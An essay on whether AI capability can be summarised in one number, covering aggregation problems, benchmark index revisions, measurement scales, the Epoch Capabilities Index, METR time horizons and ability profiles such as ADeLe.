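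The theorem assumes that the method uses only rankings. An arithmetic mean of raw percentages uses more information and meets the other conditions, since the order of X and Y depends only on their own scores. But it requires a point on one benchmark to be worth a definite amount on another. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using numbers instead of rankings does not avoid Arrow's result if each voter's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Rescaling by the best and worst models does not solve this problem, because the order of two models can then depend on a third, as it did with P, Q and R.

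Arrow's theorem shows that any method fails for some possible set of rankings, but not necessarily for those that actual benchmarks produce. If most benchmarks put the models in nearly the same order, the problem sets may never come up. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt examined seven benchmark suites that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tests in a suite disagreed about the models, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should not matter, such as adding an irrelevant model. A suite whose tests all agree gives a stable ranking, but most of its tests are redundant.

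Some of the disagreement may come from how companies prepare their models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The benchmarks then ranked the models much more similarly. This supports a single ranking, but one based on what models could do after equal training, while most users want to know how a model performs as sold.

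### Cycles that a rating hides

Ratings based on head-to-head comparisons place every model on one line, which cannot represent a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes Arena, a website where millions of users compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Artificial Analysis uses AI judges in a similar way for part of AA-Briefcase.

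Suppose judges compare three models, X, Y and Z, two at a time, with 100 comparisons for each pair. X beats Y 90 times, Y beats Z 60 times, and Z beats X 60 times. The standard Elo-style method finds the ratings that best account for each model's total wins, which are 130 for X, 100 for Z and 70 for Y. If Z's rating is set at 1,000, X gets about 1,072 and Y about 928.

| Pair | Actual result | Result implied by the ratings |
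|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X wins 90% | X wins 70% |
| Y against Z | Y wins 60% | Z wins 60% |
| Z against X | Z wins 60% | X wins 60% |

The ratings predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairs. More comparisons would not help, because the error comes from using a single scale, not from chance. X is still the best choice against rivals who are equally likely to use Y or Z, but Z is the better choice for someone deciding between X and Z. Publishing the win rate for every pair would show a cycle that the ratings leave out.

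### The Artificial Analysis index in 2026

Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index several times in 2026, which makes it possible to see how much a score depends on the tests. The index is a weighted arithmetic mean. The table gives its weights in per cent, the share of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private, and the leading score soon after each change:

| Version | Agents | Coding | General | Science | Private tests | Top score |
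|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | – | 50 |
| 4.1 (June to August) | 34 | 24 | 18 | 24 | 20 | 63 (August) |
| 4.2 (September) | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 40 | – |
| 4.3 (September) | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 45 | 53 |
| 5.0 (October) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 60 | 58 |

In the January change alone, harder tests replaced three that the best models had nearly mastered, which cut the top score from 73 to 50 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*). By August, Claude Opus 5 led with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

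On 4 September the company added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, and dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major releases, but that progress had become too fast to wait for the next full version. It also doubled the weight of private tests to make it harder for developers to train for the index. Later that month it replaced two more tests. On version 4.3, Claude Opus 5 scored 51, 12 points less than in August, though nothing suggests that the model had become worse.

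The changes also produced a tie at the top of the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2, but Artificial Analysis gave both 53 on version 4.3, which changed the tests but not the category weights. Fable scored higher on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Astra scored higher on the two new tests, including 59.1 per cent against 52.0 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks at a computer's command line. A small change in the weights would break this tie. Moving 5 per cent of the total weight to Terminal-Bench from a test on which the two were equal would gain Astra about 0.4 points on Fable.

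The index lets a strength on one test offset a weakness on another, but some of its tests limit this kind of offsetting within a task. On AutomationBench-AA, which simulates business software, a model gets partial credit for each objective it completes but zero for the whole task if it breaks a rule, for instance by changing something it should have left alone. On GDP.pdf, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. An arithmetic index can therefore include much of the stricter approach, depending on how its designers score each task.

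Version 5 brought a larger shift in October. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) grew from 3 points to 12, counting one not yet released for download, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The article attributes this to private questions, which developers cannot practise on. That is plausible, but the new version also gave more weight to long practical tasks, and the overall figures do not separate the two effects. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall but led on only three of the nine tests.

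### The comparison with price indices

Artificial Analysis says that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but calls it "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". People who defend such composite scores can point to consumer price indices. Statisticians have to decide how much weight to give haircuts relative to bread, because no natural fact settles it, and they regularly change the basket of goods. Even so, few people would prefer a list of ten thousand prices, and governments use the index to adjust pensions.

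The comparison shows that a number can depend on conventions and still be useful. Price indices also have features that AI indices lack. Their weights come from surveys of what households spend, and every price is in the same currency. If food prices rise 10 per cent and electronics prices fall 10 per cent, a household that spends equally on both faces no inflation, while one that spends 80 per cent on food faces 6 per cent. Both figures are correct, because each describes a particular household. When statisticians change the basket, they also calculate the old and new versions for the same period and link them, so that the change does not look like a jump in prices. Artificial Analysis introduced something similar with version 5, a separate Progress Index that places models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale.

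Data on actual work could supply the missing weights. In July 2026, as The Decoder reports, Artificial Analysis introduced indices for six fields, including law, medicine and finance. Each index weights skills by how often they come up in the field's jobs, according to a US government database of occupations. Claude Fable 5 led all six, as well as the company's existing indices for coding and agents, so it came first whichever of these weightings a buyer preferred. Below the top few models, the order changed considerably from field to field, so a law firm and an engineering company choosing between those cheaper models could both be right to pick different ones.

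## Whether the units on the scale mean anything

A buyer who wants the better of two models needs only a ranking, but someone who claims that AI is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger step than another, also needs to know how far apart the models are.

### Stevens's types of scale

In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types. The types differ in how far someone can change the numbers without losing information.

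| Type | Changes that keep the information | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling | Numbers on players' shirts | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | More or less |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Celsius | One gap is twice another |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Kelvin | One amount is twice another |

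A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so it makes sense to say that one temperature on it is twice another.

*S. S. Stevens Revisited* includes a later version of Stevens's table, which lists raw test scores as ordinal and puts standard scores, such as IQ scores, under interval scales with a question mark. The doubt is reasonable because a traditional IQ test ranks people and then spreads the ranks over a bell curve. The gap between 100 and 115 equals the gap between 115 and 130 because the test's designers decided it should. Statisticians also dispute how much weight Stevens's four types of scale deserve. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*,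 Velleman and Wilkinson complained that designers of statistical software relied on the types without answering old criticisms.

### Michell's objection and the test he proposed

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, distinguishes showing that an attribute is a quantity from building an instrument to estimate how much of it there is (*Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, 1997). He believes that psychologists built the instruments but never seriously tested whether abilities are quantities (*Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, 2000). He partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Michell points out that anyone who accepts this definition has no need to ask whether the attribute is a quantity (*Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, 2008).

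Michell proposed a way to check, additive conjoint measurement, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey had published in 1964. Nobody can lay two abilities end to end like rods. But a test score depends on both the test-taker's ability and the test's easiness, and the order of the scores can show whether ability and easiness add together like lengths.

For that to be true, the test-takers must come in the same order on every test, and the tests must come in the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. These imaginary scores meet both conditions:

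| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 75 | 50 |
| Q | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| R | 55 | 40 | 20 |

The scores also fail a condition called double cancellation. Suppose a model's score depends on the sum of its ability and the test's easiness. P does better on the medium test than Q does on the easy one (75 against 70), so P's lead over Q in ability must be larger than the difference in difficulty between those tests. Q does better on the hard test than R does on the medium one (45 against 40), so Q's lead over R must be larger than the difference between medium and hard. P's lead over R must then be larger than the whole difference between easy and hard, so P should do better on the hard test than R does on the easy one. But P scores 50 and R scores 55. No rescaling of the percentages that preserves their order can turn them into sums of ability and easiness,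 even though the ranking of the models is clear.

If results from a finely spaced range of models and tests passed all such checks, they would determine the distances between the models, leaving only the zero and the unit to choose. The data on AI fall far short of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores are missing. Luck also affects scores, and the order of the models varies from test to test.

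### How Epoch AI calculates its index

To place AI models and benchmarks on one axis, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an item response model, as modern IQ tests do. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)).

- C is the capability of the AI model. After a change of units, this is the ECI.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same axis as C. A model with C equal to D scores 50 per cent.
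- α is the slope of the benchmark. If all its questions are about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, and α is large. If the questions range from easy to very hard, α is small.
- σ is the link function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI uses the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Only the scores are known at the start, so a computer program adjusts C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on several benchmarks connect easy tests to hard ones. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but 1 per cent on a mock mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 87 per cent on the same competition and 25 per cent on FrontierMath, which is much harder. The mock competition therefore helps place arithmetic and research-level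 mathematics on one axis.

The formula does not fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every C and D changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index fixed these two models at 130 and 150, so a difference of 0.84 became 20 points, or about 24 points per original unit. GPT-4, at 1.60 in the paper, converts to about 125, close to the 125.7 that Epoch AI later published.

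Anders Celsius similarly used two fixed points, but fixed points do not determine the spacing of values between them. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at two marked temperatures and disagree halfway between them, because the liquids expand differently. In the ECI, the spacing between the fixed points depends on the shape of σ.

### The link function and the distances

Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued in August 2026 that the distances come from this assumed curve and not from the models. His essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, uses the example of scores of 27, 50 and 88 per cent on one benchmark. On the logistic curve, with α = 1, these correspond to capabilities of −1, 0 and 2 relative to the benchmark's difficulty, so the gain in capability from 50 to 88 per cent is twice the gain from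 27 to 50.

Other curves give different results. The complementary log-log curve, 1 − e^(−e^x), rises slowly from 0 and approaches 1 quickly, while the log-log curve does the reverse. Another option is a straight line that stops at 0 and 1.

| Link function | Gain from 27% to 50% | Gain from 50% to 88% | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
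| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Log-log | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

All four curves keep the models in the same order, and the benchmark scores don't show which curve is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the logistic curve explained 86.4 per cent of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8 per cent. In chess, by contrast, rating officials changed from a normal curve to a logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. The curves differ most when a model's ability is far from a benchmark's difficulty, which is also where AI benchmarks are least informative.

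Lewis calls the choice of curve a relatively minor problem. He replaced each model's ECI with its rank, which removes all information about distances, and the ranks correlated at about 0.97 with the original values. The broad picture would therefore look similar with any sensible curve, but a different curve could easily change which of two minor upgrades looks larger.

Lewis is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the scores determine only the order of the models. Researchers could instead use only benchmarks with equal slopes. In this special case, called the Rasch model, an extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. Lewis accepts that such a scale could have real intervals, but they would be intervals in the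 odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. A model that doubles its odds on mathematics questions isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics.

Psychologists had a similar argument two decades earlier. *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) argues that Michell's criticism is largely irrelevant to item response models. Michell (2004) replied that any claim to measure with these models rests on an assumption about how people's "errors" are distributed.

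Lewis describes a paradox that Michell noticed. If each question had a level of ability above which everyone got it right and below which everyone got it wrong, the results would show only the order of people's abilities. The distances between people come from inconsistent answers, so better questions would make them disappear. This is less of a paradox if ability is a matter of probability. Two chess players who win 60 and 80 per cent of their games against the same opponent differ by an amount as well as in order. The objection is stronger if the inconsistency comes from careless mistakes or badly written questions.

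### Tests that change along with the models

People prefer benchmarks that distinguish between current models, so the tests change as the models do. A change in the tests can then look like a change in the speed of AI progress.

Suppose capability grows by one unit a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27 per cent, and the next year's model scores 50 per cent. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the same progress raises the score from 12 to 50 per cent. The formula corrects for the steeper slope if the estimate of that slope is accurate. Treating the slope as 1 would give two units of progress instead of one.

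Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many of the new ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the same period, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are especially good at such tasks. The index may have shown faster progress partly because its measure of general capability had shifted towards the tasks that reasoning models did best.

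He calls this evidence far from conclusive. The slopes may really have increased, and the formula may have corrected for them properly. Very easy and very hard tests may also appear to have shallow slopes because most models score near the top or bottom. Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in three other measures and found it in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizon, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope. This fits Lewis's explanation, but three comparisons are too few to show whether it is correct.

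*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes two checks on the upward trend. Dropping benchmarks at random a hundred times gave a median growth rate of 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full data. Models also did only slightly better on benchmarks that AI companies report than on others, by 0.12 units, which could be chance. So neither a few unusual tests nor heavy training for particular tests explains the trend. But the checks would miss a bias that most new benchmarks share. A more direct test would score each model only on benchmarks published before its release, though this would leave even fewer scores to work with.

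### Hours instead of points

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids an abstract unit by measuring tasks in human working time. It records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and then tests AI models on them. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The formula has almost the same form as Epoch AI's:

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t)).

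Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's horizon, the value of t at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. The logarithm of h replaces capability, and the logarithm of t replaces difficulty.

Lewis cites 2026 figures from METR that put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's at 719. Minutes form a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that Opus 4.6 can handle tasks about 2.5 times as long.

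A chart of time horizons curves sharply upwards, while a chart of the ECI is close to a straight line. The two do not disagree. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the horizon:

| ECI | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, as a multiple of the first | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Steady progress on the ECI corresponds to exponential progress in hours, so someone can use much the same evidence to show AI advancing steadily or exponentially, depending on which measure they plot.

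Treating hours as units of capability has strange results. The upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would count as a greater advance than the whole earlier history of AI, because it added 426 minutes to Opus 4.5's 293. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and Lewis notes that on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, its gain was only 40 per cent as large as everything before it. But anything that keeps doubling eventually produces gains this large, since each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined.

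Lewis suggests that the exponential curve comes from people more than from AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child might need minutes for a sum that an adult does in a second, and the adult might need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves in an hour. On tasks from METR's own codebase, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to set the human times. So a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of people. Choosing a faster group would lower every model's horizon but probably leave the doubling time much the same.

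The case that hours measure economic value is stronger, because employers pay for time, but the connection is loose. While horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software developers' productivity went from a 20 per cent loss to a 20 per cent gain, though the second estimate came with many caveats. METR has also warned repeatedly that its tasks are tidier than most real work, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do an employee's day of work. Estimates of the longest horizons, including that of Opus 4.6, are also very uncertain.

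The mix of tasks can distort the horizon too. About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short, and they seem to separate good models from bad ones less sharply than the longer tasks do. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on these short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25 per cent, so a model that improved in this way would appear to have got worse. This happens because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, and it then crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

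### The case for Epoch AI's units

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It does not claim that other things people care about rise in step with the index.

The index does not match people's impressions very well. Many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it was about 1.6 times as large on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and about 30 times as large in hours of time horizon. The paper offers two explanations: several strong models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the early data are sparse. Lewis thinks the formula mostly determines the sizes of the steps.

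A better defence of Epoch AI's scale is that regularities appear on it. The formula includes no dates or information about computing power, yet estimated capability rises in roughly a straight line over time and with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Estimated capability also explains 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Physicists settled on a temperature scale partly because it made the laws of heat simple, and a capability scale could gain acceptance in the same way.

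So far this is weak support for the ECI's intervals. METR and Epoch AI both use logistic curves, so their results are more likely to line up. The straight line over time may partly reflect how steadily designers produce harder tests. The match also doesn't show which version of the ECI to use, since an exponential version would fit the horizon itself about as well as the ECI fits the horizon's logarithm.

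Still, the ECI is more than a ranking. Lewis grants that people can often order large gaps by size even when they cannot measure them. Nearly everyone would agree, for example, that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Likewise, it is safe to say that GPT-5 is much further from GPT-4 than from o3, which OpenAI released four months before GPT-5. The handbook chapter *Representational Measurement Theory* takes a similar middle position on psychology. It accepts that the classical methods of physical measurement mostly do not suit the mind, but rejects the conclusion that sound psychological measurement is impossible.

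### Which claims of acceleration survive

Gradual acceleration on a chart is weak evidence that capability itself is accelerating, because a change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve.

A sudden change of pace is harder to remove. Suppose someone replaces capability C with f(C), where f is any smooth, rising function. The speed of progress on the new scale is

f′(C) × dC/dt.

C is almost the same just before and just after a sudden break, so f′(C) is too. If progress became twice as fast overnight on the old scale, it also became twice as fast on the new one. Switching all benchmarks from one smooth link function to another would therefore probably not remove such a break.

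*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a possible break in April 2024, when progress at the frontier sped up by a factor of 1.95, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's researchers found that the doubling time of the horizon may have fallen from seven months to four in the same year, which is a speedup of 1.75 times. At about that time, newer benchmarks joined the ECI, and the best models were moving from METR's short tasks to its longer ones. If these shifts changed the scales, they could have produced both results, so Lewis's argument about changing tests is a more serious challenge to the 2024 acceleration than his argument about the link function.

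The speed-up may also have been gradual. Two straight lines fitted to a smooth curve will show a break somewhere, and the speeds on either side are averages over many months. When the paper tested its method on simulated data with no acceleration, the method wrongly detected acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. The increase in the real data also fell just short of the doubling the paper had set as its threshold.

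Some claims about speed don't require a unit of capability. If a company goes from matching each of its rival's models nine months later to matching them six months later, it is catching up on every scale that ranks the models in the same order. METR's doubling times also have meaning as measures of hours of work on its own tasks, even if nobody can convert those hours into amounts of intelligence.

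## Whether a profile does better than one number

Critics of single scores usually want researchers to publish a profile, which gives a separate score for each ability and no total. A profile can show why a system fails. Suppose a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question needs levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average (2.25) is above the question's (1.25), so comparing averages predicts success. But the question needs level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2, so comparing profiles predicts failure.

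These levels come from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") method. The paper provides the best test so far of whether profiles predict better than a single number does.

### How ADeLe builds a profile

The method starts by rating each question on 18 scales. Eleven are for mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five are for fields of knowledge. The last two are for how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A written rubric describes each level from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. In one well-known puzzle, a child has to say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding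 other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each question also gets a nineteenth number for how hard its answer is to guess.

At level *l*, a group of about 10ˡ people should have more than a 95 per cent chance of including someone who can answer correctly, so level 3 corresponds to a group of about a thousand.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

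Next, a model answers all the questions, and the researchers plot its success rate against the level of each demand. Most questions need several abilities at once, so to plot level 3 of natural science, for example, they use only questions on which no other demand is above 3. They fit a logistic curve to the points, and the model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B's natural science ability was 4.3.

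This ability score is more stable than a percentage. Llama answered 62 per cent of these science questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its percentage would fall below 40, but its ability score would still be 4.3, because the curve uses the success rate at each difficulty level. The calculation also needs only one model's answers, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates all models and benchmarks together, so adding new ones can shift its scores.

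But the scores are not fully separate. A level 5 science question may also need level 5 mathematics, so weak mathematics can lower a model's science score. The researchers also assume that every model's success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumed point half the weight when fitting each curve. Some strong models score above 5, but the test has few questions that hard, so the highest scores depend heavily on this assumption.

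OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate of the 15 models tested. Larger models had more knowledge. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logic, quantitative problems and picking out relevant information. They were also better at understanding other minds, but that result is based on only about 300 questions.

Researchers can also use ADeLe to check what a benchmark tests. In an essay urging others to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities the designers of 14 benchmarks meant to test with those the questions required. The closest match was 40 per cent, and nine benchmarks had no match. Someone who builds a profile by labelling one benchmark "reasoning" and another "language" may therefore be measuring neither ability.

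### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared this method with two predictors that use the text of the question, one based on word meanings and the other a small Llama model that they fine-tuned.

When Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the method in *Nature*, they added an alternative for comparison, in which GPT-4o gave each question a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5. If a single scale were enough, a question's difficulty and a model's ability would be the only things needed to predict success.

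The table shows how well each predictor separates questions that a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
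|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Six of the ADeLe numbers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All 19 ADeLe numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

(The captions in the *Nature* supplement seem to swap the last two columns for the single rating. The order here follows the ADeLe figures that they quote for comparison.)

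The profile beats the single difficulty rating by 0.11 on familiar and new tasks, but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. Its predicted success rates are also more accurate. On new benchmarks, they are off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the single rating.

The profile's lead over the single rating on new benchmarks comes mostly from older kinds of model. In a simple average, the lead is about 0.08 for the nine models that answer directly and less than 0.02 for the six that reason at length first. For two of those six, the single rating does slightly better. This matters because the leading models of 2026 also reason at length. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for reasoning models partly to a shortage of very hard questions, which harder tests could fix. The profile still predicts the six models' success rates more accurately, with an error of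 about 3 points against 8 for the single rating.

Some of the profile's advantage comes from three of its 19 numbers that don't measure mental abilities: how easy a question is to guess, how unusual it is and how long it takes. Without these three, its lead on new benchmarks falls from 0.05 to 0.03. A defender of the single scale could reasonably add a correction for guessing, as many item response models do, and use more than five levels of difficulty. Nobody has yet compared the profile with a single scale improved in these ways.

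The researchers also tried a simple formula that needs no training. It converts the gap between the model's ability and the question's demand on each scale into a probability, then combines these with a power mean. The best of the three exponents they report was 0.25, which scored 0.76 on the same measure, while the arithmetic and geometric means both scored 0.74. This suggests that a strength only partly makes up for a weakness, although the differences are small.

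### Four axes for people and machines

ADeLe's designers chose its scales in advance. In 2026, other researchers looked for separate abilities in benchmark scores by extending the Epoch Capabilities Index from one axis to four. They also added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts.

People and AI models find different tests hard. Science and engineering graduates score 98 per cent on the first ARC-AGI puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, highly educated people from other fields score 22 per cent, slightly below chance. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single scale has to rank such people either above or below a given model, so it can't match both results.

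In the four-axis version, every test-taker has four abilities, and every benchmark has a positive weight for each of them. The weighted total, compared with the benchmark's difficulty, gives the expected score. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most on each one:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
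| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and knowledge tests | Unknown, because no leading model has taken the main tests |

Scores on the second axis seem to depend more on broad recall than on the ability to do research. On one chemistry test, specialists with doctorates scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent.

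Four axes also predict better than one. The researchers hid each score in turn and checked how much probability the statistical model had assigned to the true value. On the logarithmic measure they used, four axes beat one by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33, so chance cannot explain the difference. But each prediction could use other scores from the same benchmark, so this was an easier test than predicting results on a new benchmark. The comparison also includes people and the puzzles they find easy, where a single axis does worst, so it doesn't show how much four axes would help with AI models alone.

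The axes are less certain than that result. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, about six for each test-taker. When the researchers fitted the axes to the scores alone, repeated runs produced two different sets. To get a single set, they assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence.

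Language models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have "jagged" abilities, though the ADeLe Team argues that these two claims are inconsistent. The first claim compares models with one another, while the second usually compares them with people. If every model is better at recalling facts than at solving puzzles, but newer models improve at both, one number will rank the models well but give a misleading comparison between any of them and a person.

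### Choosing the abilities

Google DeepMind proposed its own profile in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The framework draws on psychology and neuroscience to describe AI systems in relation to ten human cognitive abilities, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking). Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier helped write the best-known formula for intelligence as a single quantity.

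DeepMind hypothesizes that these ten abilities are important for general intelligence. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework together with a public competition to build tests for it, because researchers lacked good tools for measuring general intelligence. The ADeLe Team objects that the framework can't predict performance well because it has no general scales like the team's own. That objection is fair for a list of abilities without tests, but good tests could improve the framework's predictions.

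A profile built on poorly chosen categories can predict worse than a single number. The ADeLe Team says that the initial list of abilities matters little if researchers then select the dimensions that predict best. But Zhou and colleagues also tried Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, and a list of common uses for chatbots. On new benchmarks these scored 0.58 and 0.56, compared with 0.70 for one difficulty rating.

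Even well-chosen abilities overlap. Two pairs of ADeLe's scales correlate above 0.8, and six of its 19 numbers predict almost as well as the full set. But the most useful numbers differ between families of models, so a short list that suits one family may not suit another.

A profile also needs more data than one score, but 6,179 of ADeLe's questions gave nearly the same profiles as the full 16,108. *Scales++* (2025) uses ADeLe's scales to choose smaller sets of test questions. Neither approach can supply good questions for an ability that existing benchmarks barely test, such as understanding other minds.

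### What one number predicts well

A single index is most useful for predicting how whole models compare on broad tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, closely tracks METR's time horizons, and Zhu predicted scores on hidden benchmarks only slightly better with three factors than with one. A buyer who wants a generally capable model therefore loses little information by looking at only one number.

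A single score is much less useful to a hospital that wants to know which questions a model will get wrong. If the hospital knows only that the model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, it can only assume an 80 per cent chance of a correct answer on every question. A single difficulty rating for each question improves these predictions a great deal, and ADeLe's profile adds a smaller improvement.

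### Thresholds without a total

People who decide whether to release or regulate a model often need a yes or no answer, which seems to favour a single score. But they can set a threshold on the ability that matters for the decision. Suppose a regulator is worried about help with chemical weapons and has these imaginary ability levels for two systems:

| System | Logic | Understanding people | Chemistry | Average |
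|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.7 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 |

A rule that requires extra safeguards when the average score reaches 4 would apply to Y but miss X. Requiring them when the chemistry score reaches 5 would cover X, and nobody would have to decide how to weigh chemistry against logic. If the danger depends on two abilities together, the rule can set a minimum score for each.

Someone still has to choose the ability thresholds. On ADeLe's scales, a model with an ability of 2 succeeds on only about half of level 2 questions, so a hospital that wants 95 per cent success at that level needs a model with a higher ability, about 4.9 if the logistic curve has a slope of 1.

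Regulators could also use a cheap overall index to decide which models to test in detail. This would save money when dangerous abilities rise along with general ones, but it would miss a specialised system like X. Regulators would need another reason to test such a system, such as the data its developer trained it on.

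## Whether AI systems can simulate real-world interaction

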